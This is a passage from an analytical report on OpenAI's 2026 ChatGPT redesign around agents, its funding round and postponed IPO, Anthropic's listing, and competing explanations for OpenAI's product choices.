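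Dina notes in his account of these reports that OpenAI justified the higher figure by citing growing demand for Codex and its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one of the most direct links between OpenAI's valuation and Codex, the product at the centre of the redesign. OpenAI used Codex's growth to argue for a higher price as soon as it had the chance, but that was two months after the launch, so it isn't evidence of what executives were thinking in March.

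| 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March round | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Reported goal for the listing, June | Not reported | $1 trillion |
| Investors' proposal, mid-September | Not reported | $1.2 trillion |
| OpenAI's view of its worth, mid-September | Not reported | At least $1.5 trillion |
| Plan outlined in September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Revised plan | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

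OpenAI cut the round by a third and the minimum valuation by about 11%. EconoTimes reports that it did so because investors were less interested than it had expected. The final price was much closer to what investors had first proposed than to what OpenAI had wanted. Deutscher, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that investors transferred about $11 billion on 6 November. By December, OpenAI had still not completed the smaller round and was keeping it open to other investors.

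Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* links the fundraising difficulty to operating losses nearly 24 times as large as Anthropic's. That ratio is correct for the third quarter if stock-based pay is included, but it is so large mainly because Anthropic nearly broke even. The absolute size of OpenAI's loss probably worried investors more.

The round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 47% more than in March, so it did not fail on price. Almost no other private company could raise even $11 billion in one day. But the shortfall suggests that OpenAI had been right to worry about how the stock market would receive it. If a small number of large investors, who can ask the company detailed questions, hesitated to provide $20 billion at that valuation, selling several times as much stock to the public at a similar price would have been risky.

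By mid-September, investors in the round had offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, yet the company still ruled out listing in 2026. This weakens the explanation that Altman was simply waiting for a $1 trillion valuation. He may have wanted a higher valuation as the offers rose, or there may no longer have been enough time to complete the listing before the end of the year. The safety concerns may also have contributed by then.

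One person told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. That estimate is consistent with OpenAI's 2026 cash burn, at which $20 billion would last slightly less than two quarters. But the company already had more than $130 billion in the bank, so it did not strictly need the new money to delay the listing.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public first, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced the shares at $83 and that the SEC had declared its registration effective that day. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes this as a record and puts SpaceX's June offering at $75 billion. Ma's higher figure of $85 billion for SpaceX may include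 extra shares that its banks had an option to buy.

Anthropic's banks also had such an option and used all of it. The sale closed on 20 November at a total of 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, so Anthropic received roughly $91.6 billion before fees, excluding a separate private sale that closed at the same time. That is about three-quarters of what OpenAI had raised privately in March. OpenAI had already raised more than the largest IPO in history without publishing its accounts, so it had less to gain from a quick listing than Anthropic's record sale might suggest.

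OpenAI's own finances were probably a bigger obstacle to listing than unsettled markets. Anthropic, another very large AI company, listed in November. Its shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic could show investors faster growth over the year and an adjusted operating profit, while OpenAI could show neither.

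Anthropic's listing is also relevant to Altman's safety argument. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and Anthropic went public less than ten weeks later. Amodei evidently didn't think the same concerns ruled out selling shares. Altman may have judged differently for OpenAI, but both companies faced the same public alarm about AI, and Anthropic, which had the better accounts, went ahead.

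## What was launched in July 2026 and how revenue changed

The product OpenAI launched clearly steers people who use ChatGPT at work towards agents, as premise 1 requires, but it does much less to push free users to pay. Premise 2 held up well on revenue, since business customers seem to have accounted for about four fifths of the third quarter's growth. It is much harder to tell how much of that growth the redesign caused, because OpenAI released a new model the same day.

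### The launch of 9 July

The launch came 32 days after the Financial Times report. Its main addition was ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks built on Codex technology. It ran on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released the same day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), ChatGPT Work can collect material from a user's apps and files, turn it into spreadsheets, slides or documents, and work on a project for hours. Users can also schedule it, for example to check websites every morning and send a report on any changes.

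The new desktop app has three views: Chat for questions and conversation, Work for research and office documents, and Codex for software. It includes a browser and can click and type in other programs. People who had the separate Codex app received the new app as an ordinary update, and it opened in the Codex view. People with the old ChatGPT desktop app had to download the new one but could keep the old one, renamed ChatGPT Classic. ChatGPT Classic still gets new models and security fixes, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

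OpenAI also announced that it would begin shutting down the Atlas browser, but gave no end date. The desktop app's browser and an extension for Google Chrome would replace it.

Access depended on both the plan and the device:

| Plan | ChatGPT Work on web and mobile | New desktop app |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Not part of the July rollout | Chat, Work and Codex |
| Plus and Business | Within a few days | Chat, Work and Codex |
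| Pro, Enterprise and Edu (for schools and universities) | From 9 July | Chat, Work and Codex |

### How the product compared with the June report

The Financial Times was right about the date and the general direction, and less accurate about the details:

| June report | July launch | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A super-app within weeks | Chat, an office agent, coding and a browser in one desktop app | Yes |
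| Updates to the website and mobile apps first | ChatGPT Work on both, but the fullest version on desktop | Partly |
| A more prominent place for Codex | One of two choices in the desktop menu, but not selectable on web or mobile | Mostly |
| Prompts towards coding, images and partners such as Canva and Booking.com | Suggestions for plugins, mostly for office software | Partly |
| A personal agent for life and work | An agent presented almost entirely through office tasks | Partly |
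| "Chat is dead" | Chat kept as its own view | No |

Phone users on eligible plans got ChatGPT Work, but they could reach Codex only by connecting to supported conversations on their desktop computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* was therefore only partly right in June when it described an overhaul that left the mobile app unchanged.

The merger was also looser than Brockman's "one unified agentic experience" suggested. Codex kept its own view and history. In an internal memo quoted by eWeek, Fidji Simo complained that "Fragmentation has been slowing us down", but for a while after the launch some users had ChatGPT, ChatGPT Classic and Atlas on the same computer. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, still called the product OpenAI's "long-awaited super app".

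OpenAI steered users towards business use. It suggested that new users start with a month-end budget, a marketing brief or preparation for a sales meeting. The apps it listed for ChatGPT Work to connect to included Slack, Microsoft Teams and Salesforce, and ChatGPT could suggest relevant plugins during a conversation. Travel and design partners had a much smaller part than the June report implied. The closest match to the reported steering towards outside companies came in November, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in the form of agents that online shops and services can sponsor inside ChatGPT, as 金融界 reports.

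Heavier use of ChatGPT Work can also lead to higher spending. It draws on a plan's allowance in the same way as Codex, so a long task uses more of the allowance than a short one. On an Enterprise plan, an employee who runs out can ask an administrator for more credits, giving details of the project and a reason. Administrators can set limits for groups or individuals, which protects the customer from a surprise bill but also makes it easier to approve extra spending where it seems worthwhile.

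The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI mainly wanted to turn free users into subscribers. Anyone with a free account could try both agents in the desktop app, which looks like a trial meant to sell subscriptions. But the many free users who only open ChatGPT on a phone or in a browser could not try ChatGPT Work in July. If OpenAI's main aim had been to convert as many free users as possible, it would probably have offered the trial where most of them would see it. Computing costs may have prevented this, since even a short trial of an agent is expensive when offered to hundreds of millions of people.

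Few of them seem to have started paying in the months that followed. 金融界 reports that The Wall Street Journal put ChatGPT's paying users at close to 100 million in the third quarter, or 8.5% of weekly users, only slightly more than in the second. One extra percentage point of weekly users would still add about 12 million subscribers, who would pay roughly $720 million a quarter at the Plus price or $290 million at the Go price.

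### How users received it

Some users found the new arrangement confusing. On 10 July the software developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation of where ChatGPT Work keeps its conversations and said it failed to clarify the product (Willison (2026)). Cloud tasks did not appear in the desktop app's Work view, and tasks begun on the desktop stayed on that computer. Someone who started a report on a phone could continue it on the website but not in the desktop app, which OpenAI was promoting as the more powerful version.

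OpenAI later fixed much of this. *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, its release notes for business customers, lists a clearer switch between ChatGPT and Codex, a single list of recent Chat and Work conversations, and syncing of cloud tasks across devices. These changes suggest that others besides Willison had trouble, although one developer's complaint is weak evidence of how most people felt. Despite the confusion, traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours.

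### User counts after the launch

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Work and Codex had 10 million users (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI launches small business program*). By late August, they had about 20 million.

Neither total can be compared with the 5 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the launch, because that figure covered only Codex. OpenAI had put the new agent inside an app that roughly a billion people already used. A Plus subscriber who tried it once on a phone to make a slide could count toward the new total without ever opening Codex. OpenAI had also relaxed its usage limits in July, so subscribers could try the agents without using up much of their allowance.

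The growth is still impressive, because prominent display alone would not have brought an unpopular product to 20 million people. But ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn, so 20 million was only about 2% of them, and most people evidently still used ChatGPT to chat.

The count also does not measure revenue. Brockman wrote in a December memo to staff that measures such as weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). For ChatGPT Work, that step would be a new subscription, a larger plan, a purchase of credits or a renewal that would not otherwise have happened.

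### Did business revenue double?

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), Brockman said at the Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from businesses. He said the company had been selling harder to them, including with Codex, to compete with Anthropic. 金融界 also claims that business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. If so, OpenAI had reached the even split it forecast for the end of the year at least three months early.

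The claim roughly fits the totals. If business customers supplied 40% of the second quarter's $6.7 billion, they paid about $2.7 billion. Doubling that gives about $5.4 billion, or 54% of the third quarter's $10 billion. Business customers would then account for $2.7 billion of the $3.3 billion increase in total revenue, or about four fifths.

The weak point is the 40%, which dates from January, because a different starting share changes the result a lot:

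| Business share, second quarter | Business revenue, second quarter | Doubled, third quarter | Business share, third quarter | Change in consumer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion | 50% | +19% |
| 40% | $2.7 billion | $5.4 billion | 54% | +15% |
| 45% | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion | 60% | +8% |
| 50% | $3.4 billion | $6.7 billion | 67% | −1% |

On 10 November, Sarah Friar gave figures that can be used to check these rows. She said that business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, that consumer revenue had grown by 20%, and that each now made up half of the total (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Those figures match the 37% row almost exactly. But 37% is lower than any business share OpenAI had given that year, and Friar had told shareholders in August that business revenue was already ahead of consumer revenue.

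"Doubled" may have been rounded up, or it may refer to a different measure. OpenAI told Forlini in December that its business "run rate", another term for annualised revenue, had doubled in the third quarter. A company might earn $1 million in each month from April to June, then $1.26 million, $1.59 million and $2 million in the next three. Its annualised revenue would double, but its quarterly revenue would rise only 62%, from $3 million to $4.85 million.

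OpenAI's business revenue probably grew faster than that. Friar said consumer revenue rose by 20%. If so, business revenue rose by 93% if it was 40% of second-quarter revenue, or by 79% if it was 50%. Its share of third-quarter revenue would then be 52% or 60%, respectively. It would therefore be safer to say that business revenue nearly doubled and made up somewhat more than half of the total than to use either executive's description.

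With consumer revenue up by 20%, business customers account for between 76% and 80% of OpenAI's revenue growth that quarter, whichever starting share is right. This is the most important finding for premise 2, because business customers are worth more according to the argument. It doesn't show whether they were also more profitable, and the company's losses still grew in dollars that quarter.

### Other causes of the growth

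Journalists gave several reasons for the third-quarter recovery, and the ChatGPT redesign was only part of one of them. The Bloomberg story in The Straits Times credits competitive new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. The Information credits demand for recent models and business products. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) comes closest to crediting the redesign, but it attributes the acceleration jointly to ChatGPT Work and the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

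**New models.** GPT-5.6 improved both ChatGPT Work and Codex, so even customers who came for the agents may have done so because of the model. OpenAI could also have put GPT-5.6 into the existing Codex app and the old ChatGPT, and won business without any redesign.

Demand for recent models and image models raised API revenue, according to 金融界, which cites The Information. This is the clearest case of growth that the redesign did not cause, because developers can use the API without opening ChatGPT, and their programs work the same whether or not Codex has its own app.

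**Price cuts.** Lower prices can raise total revenue if they attract enough new customers. The Wall Street Journal, citing outside data, reported that some companies looking for a cheaper substitute for Claude had moved to OpenAI.

杨 reports that Friar told investors that revenue from products for small and medium-sized businesses had grown more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. This may be the best sign that the redesign itself brought in money. Small companies can usually sign up online without months of negotiation, and on 21 July OpenAI started a training programme for them as part of its promotion of ChatGPT Work. Large contracts take longer, so OpenAI's new revenue chief, Dali Rajic, who arrived in August, probably had little effect on a quarter that ended in September.

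Advertising reached an annualised rate of $1 billion in August, which would bring in $250 million over a full quarter. Even if advertising had earned nothing in the second quarter, that would be less than 8% of the $3.3 billion increase in revenue. It can't be a main cause of the increase unless ad sales rose very sharply in September.

Friar also named cybersecurity products and said that OpenAI was beginning to bring assistants such as dots into companies. She said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held back sales through other cloud providers, and she expected those sales to help in 2027.

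### How much the redesign caused

Revenue rose by 20% in July alone, according to The Next Web, compared with 18% in the whole of the second quarter. The new ChatGPT was available for 23 days of July, so the timing supports the view that the redesign helped. OpenAI cut the price of its smaller Luna model by 80% only at the end of the month, so that cut can't explain much of the increase. But GPT-5.6 was available for the same 23 days as ChatGPT Work, so comparing June with July can't separate their effects.

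A rough calculation suggests that new users of the agents could not have produced all the growth in business revenue. At $150 a month, the middle of OpenAI's estimate for a developer who uses Codex, it would take about 6 million additional business users paying for the entire quarter to bring in $2.7 billion. The agents gained roughly 15 million users between early July and late August, but many were individuals on free or $20 plans, many arrived halfway through the quarter, and some already worked for paying customers. Existing Codex users may have contributed some of the remaining growth by spending more, but a good part of it must have come from the API and higher spending elsewhere.

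Later events slightly strengthen the case that the models raised revenue. Annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, although the redesigned ChatGPT was still in place. The Wall Street Journal partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini reports that one early tester "genuinely hated" aspects of it and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. If a disappointing model can help to stop OpenAI's growth, a good one probably contributed a lot to the earlier rise. The redesign could still have had a large effect, because a new product can raise sales once, as interested customers sign up, and then leave them at the higher level.

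The redesign therefore probably contributed substantially in the third quarter, especially among small businesses, but it would be a mistake to credit it with most of the $3.3 billion.

OpenAI almost certainly has the data for a better estimate. The simplest useful figure would be monthly revenue split into the API, business seats, usage charges, consumer subscriptions and advertising. API customers could buy the new models but did not depend on the new ChatGPT, so they offer a partial comparison. If API revenue grew by 60% and revenue from ChatGPT and Codex business plans grew by 110%, some of the 50-point difference would be due to the redesign. The estimate would still be imperfect, because prices and sales efforts differed between the two groups.

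To judge whether the new app led individuals to subscribe, OpenAI could look at what they did shortly before they paid. A free user who reached the ChatGPT Work usage limit in the desktop app and bought Plus ten minutes later is much better evidence than a rise in total subscriptions. Comparing people who installed the new app with those who stayed on ChatGPT Classic would be misleading, because the people most eager to use agents would have switched first.

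The most reliable method would be for OpenAI to randomly assign users to the new or old ChatGPT, offer both groups GPT-5.6 at the same prices, and compare their spending over several months. Technology companies often test smaller changes this way. A prospectus might include revenue by product, but companies seldom publish the results of these experiments.

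## Rivalry, belief in agents and scarce computing as other explanations

Premise 5, that no other explanation fits the facts as well as revenue and the listing, is probably the weakest of the five. Rivalry with Anthropic explains OpenAI's backing of coding and office agents at least as well as a general wish for revenue does. OpenAI was also already planning to turn ChatGPT into an assistant about a year before the press reported its plan to list in 2026. A shortage of computing helps explain what OpenAI closed in March, but not what it chose to promote.

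These explanations can all be true at once, so a fact helps us choose between them only if we would expect it under one but not another. Almost anything a company sells is consistent with wanting revenue.

### Rivalry with Anthropic

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. A year later its annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of 2026, according to company figures in 凤凰网's *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026). Business subscriptions had quadrupled over the same period. Claude Code was still small next to OpenAI, whose first-quarter revenue came to about $23 billion at an annual rate, but OpenAI's leaders had just seen its revenue double when they settled on the super-app in March.

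Anthropic was also moving beyond programmers. Its office agent, Cowork, caused what Olson calls a "stock market freakout" in January. In May, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in an index that the finance company Ramp compiles from the spending of thousands of businesses, with an adoption rate among US businesses of 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%. Nolan attributes the change largely to Claude Code. The lead is small, and adoption rates don't show how much each business spends.

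If rivalry was the main motive, we would expect OpenAI to have copied what Anthropic was selling. A company that only wanted more money could have raised prices or built more of ChatGPT around advertising. OpenAI focused on a coding agent and then launched an office agent about six months after Anthropic's Cowork alarmed investors. These products closely resemble Anthropic's, but both companies may simply have noticed that programmers and office workers will pay for agents.

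OpenAI's executives have been fairly open about learning from Anthropic. Altman admitted in August that his company had fallen behind in research. In November, Sarah Friar said Anthropic's success with businesses had shown how much OpenAI needed distribution deals with other cloud providers, 杨 reports.

Rivalry and revenue are mostly the same motive. When a bank switches from Codex to Claude Code, OpenAI loses both the customer and its money to Anthropic. The motives differ only if OpenAI gives up income to beat Anthropic. Suppose the bank pays OpenAI $1 million a year and Anthropic offers the same service for $700,000. Matching that price makes sense for a company that only wants revenue, because $700,000 is better than nothing. But cutting the price to $400,000 makes sense mainly if OpenAI wants to keep Anthropic out or expects to charge the bank much more later.

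OpenAI gave up some income to gain users when it suspended a Codex usage limit in July. But it could reasonably have expected those users to pay later, so the suspension does little to distinguish between the motives.

Rivalry is easier to separate from the listing, because OpenAI can be compared with Microsoft, which has been a public company since 1986. In June, according to Nolan, Microsoft was planning to combine its coding assistant, its chatbot, an office tool and a new agent feature in a single app by the end of the summer. A large AI company could therefore arrive at much the same design and schedule without an IPO to prepare for. The IPO may still have been one of OpenAI's motives, since two companies can do the same thing for different reasons, but it is less necessary as an explanation.

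### Google and the contest for consumers

Google's Gemini chatbot threatened a different part of OpenAI's business. Tax Heal's *OpenAI’s Pivot Back to Tech-First Leadership* reports that Gemini's share of traffic to AI websites rose from 5.7% to 21.5%. The article gives neither dates nor a source for these numbers, so they are useful mainly as evidence that Gemini's share grew, which Olson confirms.

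Competition from Google's Gemini explains little about the product OpenAI released, though it may have made the company's leaders more worried about growth in general. A redesign meant mainly to win back consumers from Google should have appealed most to people who use a chatbot for free, often on a phone. In July those people got the least, and the image tools and travel partners that would have suited a contest with Google better had only a small part in the launch.

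### Belief in agents

The idea of an all-purpose ChatGPT is older than the 2026 listing plan. In a confidential strategy document from the end of 2024, OpenAI planned to begin "evolving ChatGPT into a super-assistant" in the first half of 2025, according to Futurism. The document became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* describes an assistant that would carry out tasks, act on a user's behalf and serve as a personal gateway to the internet. The Wall Street Journal first reported a planned listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 about 13 months after the document was written.

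OpenAI's leaders were still describing the same goal when they filed to go public. On 8 June, the day OpenAI announced its confidential filing, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that set out three aims for the company, including giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", Forrester reports. Thibault Sottiaux used the same phrase about the super-app later that month. He also told Nolan that Codex had become "very general" and was no longer specific to code. This was OpenAI's technical reason for building a consumer assistant on a programmer's tool.

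This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the project for investors in 2026. But the assistant in the strategy document was for everyday digital life, while the agent OpenAI launched in July was for office work. Belief in agents explains why OpenAI built one, but revenue and rivalry better explain why it aimed the agent at offices.

A belief in agents also doesn't easily explain the overhaul's timing. OpenAI spent 2025 releasing separate products, several of which failed to catch on and left the company fragmented, according to The Decoder (2026). If OpenAI had been sure that one assistant should replace many apps, it would have had little reason to launch a video app and a browser. Sottiaux's explanation that the models weren't ready doesn't account for the video app, though it accounts well for the failure of Operator, an earlier agent that OpenAI often had to confine to a restricted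 "sandbox" because it made mistakes when it had more freedom.

Fidji Simo gave a more convincing explanation of the change on 19 March, when she confirmed the super-app plan on X. According to TechSpot, she wrote that companies go through "phases of exploration and phases of refocus", and that once new bets start to work, "like we're seeing now with Codex", a company should concentrate on them and avoid distractions. eWeek traces the change back to an internal "code red" in late 2025, when Altman told the company to stop spreading itself so widely.

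Simo did not explain what she meant by "work". She probably meant that Codex was growing fast, that customers were paying for it and that it did its tasks well. She can't have meant reach, because Codex had fewer than 2 million weekly users at the time, roughly one for every 500 people using ChatGPT.

Forrester suggests how belief and money could both be motives. In its view, income from consumers and businesses "could fund the journey" to AGI, and the goal of reaching AGI explains the whole IPO. If OpenAI's leaders think this way, they want revenue as a means to AGI. Commentators who treat the redesign as a pure money grab would then be overstating the financial motive, though they would be right about almost every decision it led to.

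This makes it very hard to separate belief from revenue as a motive, because someone who believes in agents needs money to build them and expects them to earn it. The two motives should lead to different choices where agents lose money, since a believer would offer them anyway. In July OpenAI let free users try its agents only in the desktop app, which counts slightly against belief as the main motive, unless the company lacked the computing capacity to do more.

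### Scarce computing

Greg Brockman said in the spring that OpenAI lacked the computing power to pursue every use of its models. A chip generating a video can't run Codex at the same time, so making videos leaves less computing power for other work. If this shortage drove OpenAI's decisions, we would expect the company to have closed products that used a lot of computing power for little return. It would have had no particular reason to close products that used hardly any.

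OpenAI withdrew its video app, Sora, in March 2026, the month it confirmed the super-app. Sora needed a great deal of computing, but OpenAI also withdrew Instant Checkout that month, which needed almost no computing and let people buy things inside ChatGPT.

#### Sora

Sora let people make and share short AI-generated videos. It reached the top of Apple's App Store in October 2025 but had dropped out of the top 100 by January, and monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was closing the app (AP, 2026). In a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), the company credited a "disciplined focus on where we apply that compute" with helping it serve businesses and developers.

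Tech Newsday puts Sora's running costs at about $1 million a day, while Sacra, an investment research firm, puts them at $15 million. OpenAI's operating costs averaged about $167 million a day in the first quarter. Sora's share of that would be 0.6% by the lower estimate and 9% by the higher one.

Sacra's other numbers make the lower estimate look more realistic for early 2026. Sacra estimates that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30. At $15 million a day, users would have made 11.5 million clips daily, or more than two for each of Sora's roughly 5 million monthly users. At $1 million a day, they would have made about 770,000, or a little over one clip per user per week, which is more plausible for an app that people were abandoning. The higher estimate may describe Sora at its peak. Sacra also estimates that each clip took 40 minutes of a chip's time, so even 770,000 clips a day would have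 kept about 21,000 chips running continuously.

Closing Sora clearly freed computing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, so it saved more computing than the app alone used. But the closing also reduced OpenAI's losses and removed a distraction, so by itself it is poor evidence for any one motive.

The way OpenAI closed Sora is more informative. It planned to shut the app in April but keep the API open to developers until September. That schedule made commercial sense because developers pay for what they use and need time to change their own products. A company desperate for chips would probably have moved faster. The Sora team moved to research on simulating the physical world for robots, which is unlikely to earn OpenAI much before it lists. If executives had cared only about sales before an IPO, they would have tried to move those people to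 Codex.

Commentators disagreed about the motive. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, described OpenAI as "in a frenzy to turn a profit, or at least lose less money". Field cited Sora's enormous use of computing without a return to justify it, and OpenAI's decision to end a $1 billion deal with Disney at the same time. The Decoder considered competitive pressure from Anthropic the decisive reason. The two explanations overlap, because The Decoder also described coding, business products and agents as the most economically promising parts of the company.

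"Frenzy" is too strong, though, because OpenAI's operating loss kept growing through the third quarter. OpenAI was spending its computing budget more selectively, but it was not trying very hard to reduce its losses.

OpenAI also halted plans for data centres in Britain and Norway, according to Nolan. This is odd for a company short of computing, although new data centres take so long to build that these would have done little to relieve a shortage in 2026. The decision looks more like an attempt to limit future spending, and suggests that OpenAI was constrained by money as well as by chips.

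#### Instant Checkout

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched Instant Checkout at the end of September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it started with US sellers on Etsy and that more than a million Shopify merchants were due to follow. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) explains that the shops handled delivery and returns themselves. OpenAI collected a fee on each completed sale, according to Times of AI.

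Very few shops joined Instant Checkout. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president told an investor conference on 3 March that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT's competitors. By February, OpenAI had not built a system for collecting state sales taxes, according to Winsome Marketing's *ChatGPT Ends its In-Chat Checkout Feature*. Customers weren't keen either. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that purchases were the least common use in a March survey of people in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI tools to find answers.

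OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March. On 24 March, the day it announced the end of Sora, it said that the first version had not been flexible enough and that it would leave payment to the shops' own plugins.

A payment form uses very little computing. Asking ChatGPT to compare running shoes uses the same amount whether the shopper then pays in the chat or on the shop's website. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain this decision, which mostly freed engineers' and managers' time.

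Dropping the checkout is compatible with a revenue motive, even though the checkout was built to earn commission, because it was earning almost nothing. To use invented but generous figures, if shops had sold $50 million of goods a month through ChatGPT and OpenAI had kept 2%, it would have made $1 million a month. Its average monthly revenue in the first quarter was $1.9 billion. A company that badly wants revenue has good reason to drop such a product and move its engineers to something more promising.

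Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have given the company another reason to stop competing for shoppers. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* points out that Amazon announced the $50 billion investment on 27 February, five days before the checkout disappeared. A link is plausible but speculative, and the lack of merchants was enough to explain the decision.

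| | Sora | Instant Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | Fall 2025 | End of September 2025 |
| Withdrawn | App in April 2026, API due in September | 4 March 2026 |
| OpenAI's stated reason | Focus on where it uses computing | The first version wasn't flexible enough |
| Estimated running cost | $1 million to $15 million a day | None reported |
| Did closing it free computing? | Yes, a useful amount | Hardly any |
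| Did it cut a loss? | Yes | Probably a small one |
| Did it remove a distraction? | Yes | Yes |

Simo's explanation about avoiding distractions fits both decisions better than a shortage of computing does. A shortage also doesn't explain why OpenAI then encouraged a billion people to try agents, which use far more computing than chat and would make the shortage worse. A company short of chips still needs some other standard for allocating them, such as income, number of users or importance to its mission. Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $1.30 on a ten-second Sora video. That is more than twice what a business customer pays for a typical Codex task, even at the high end. If OpenAI ranked its products by income per chip, Codex would easily have ranked above Sora, and the ranking would have mattered more the scarcer chips were.

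### What OpenAI did after it ruled out 2026

On 11 September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and told Fortune that "we don't feel pressure on that", as Garfinkle quotes him. If a 2026 listing date had driven the redesign, OpenAI's push towards business customers should have eased after that. It continued, and in some ways became stronger.

OpenAI competed harder for business customers on price. Anthropic was taking a hard line on discounts for those who had used up the tokens they had bought, and OpenAI saw an opening and was more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

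OpenAI was less generous to people already using its agents. In November it told Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to its newest models. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reports that users would reach their limits sooner at the same price, and that OpenAI gave no figures for the change. The correction would save computing whether or not it sold any upgrades, so it fits both scarce computing and a revenue motive.

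On 31 October OpenAI announced that it was moving ChatGPT Work's agent features into the main ChatGPT interface, according to 每经网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT部分功能将与Codex共享额度* (2026). The change brought the product closer to the single experience that Brockman had promised in May.

From December, ChatGPT and Codex would also share one usage allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. TrustList's *OpenAI puts ChatGPT and Codex on one shared allowance from December* explains that previously, a programmer who had run out of Codex could still chat, and vice versa. Now a long reasoning session and a coding task would use up the same allowance, although quick "Instant" chat would not count towards it. OpenAI didn't expect most users to have to wait more often than before, but it didn't publish the size of the allowances.

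OpenAI gave subscribers another reason to try its agents. According to an OpenAI help page, $20 Plus subscribers could use its top model, GPT-6 Astra, in Work and Codex, but they needed a more expensive plan to use GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra in Chat.

Haranas's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) describes executives OpenAI had recruited from Slack, Google Cloud and ServiceNow by June for its business push. In early November OpenAI hired Cat Wu, who had managed both Claude Code and Cowork at Anthropic until 30 October. 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026) reports that Wu would lead product management for OpenAI's core products under Sottiaux, working on both business and consumer products. Putting the person who ran Anthropic's two most relevant products in charge of developing OpenAI's own is a strong sign of rivalry.

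That same week OpenAI was still looking for more business customers and promoting Codex to compete with Anthropic, according to a Reuters report summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

All this is weak evidence against the narrow claim that a date in 2026 drove the redesign. It also slightly weakens Olson's description of the spring launches as part of a "season of IPO prep", because similar launches continued after that season had officially ended. Suppose someone began with even odds that the 2026 date was the main cause. They might think that a company driven by that date had a 70% chance of continuing after the date moved, and that a company with other motives had a 95% chance. Seeing OpenAI continue should then reduce their estimate from 50% to about 42%. The percentages are invented, but the chance that a company driven by the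 date would continue should be fairly high, for several reasons.

OpenAI postponed its listing by months rather than cancelling it. If it lists in the first half of 2027, investors will look closely at its sales in late 2026, so the new date gave it a reason to push just as hard in the autumn. It was also raising money privately, and private investors care about growth too. Annualised revenue stopped growing after September, which would have worried OpenAI's leaders with or without an IPO.

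There is also no clear earlier period to compare with the months after September, because OpenAI's leaders were already considering delaying the listing when they launched the redesign. OpenAI's internal schedules from late June would be a better test. If the company had fixed the July launch date well before then, and nobody suggested moving it when the listing began to slip, the listing date probably had little influence on the launch date.
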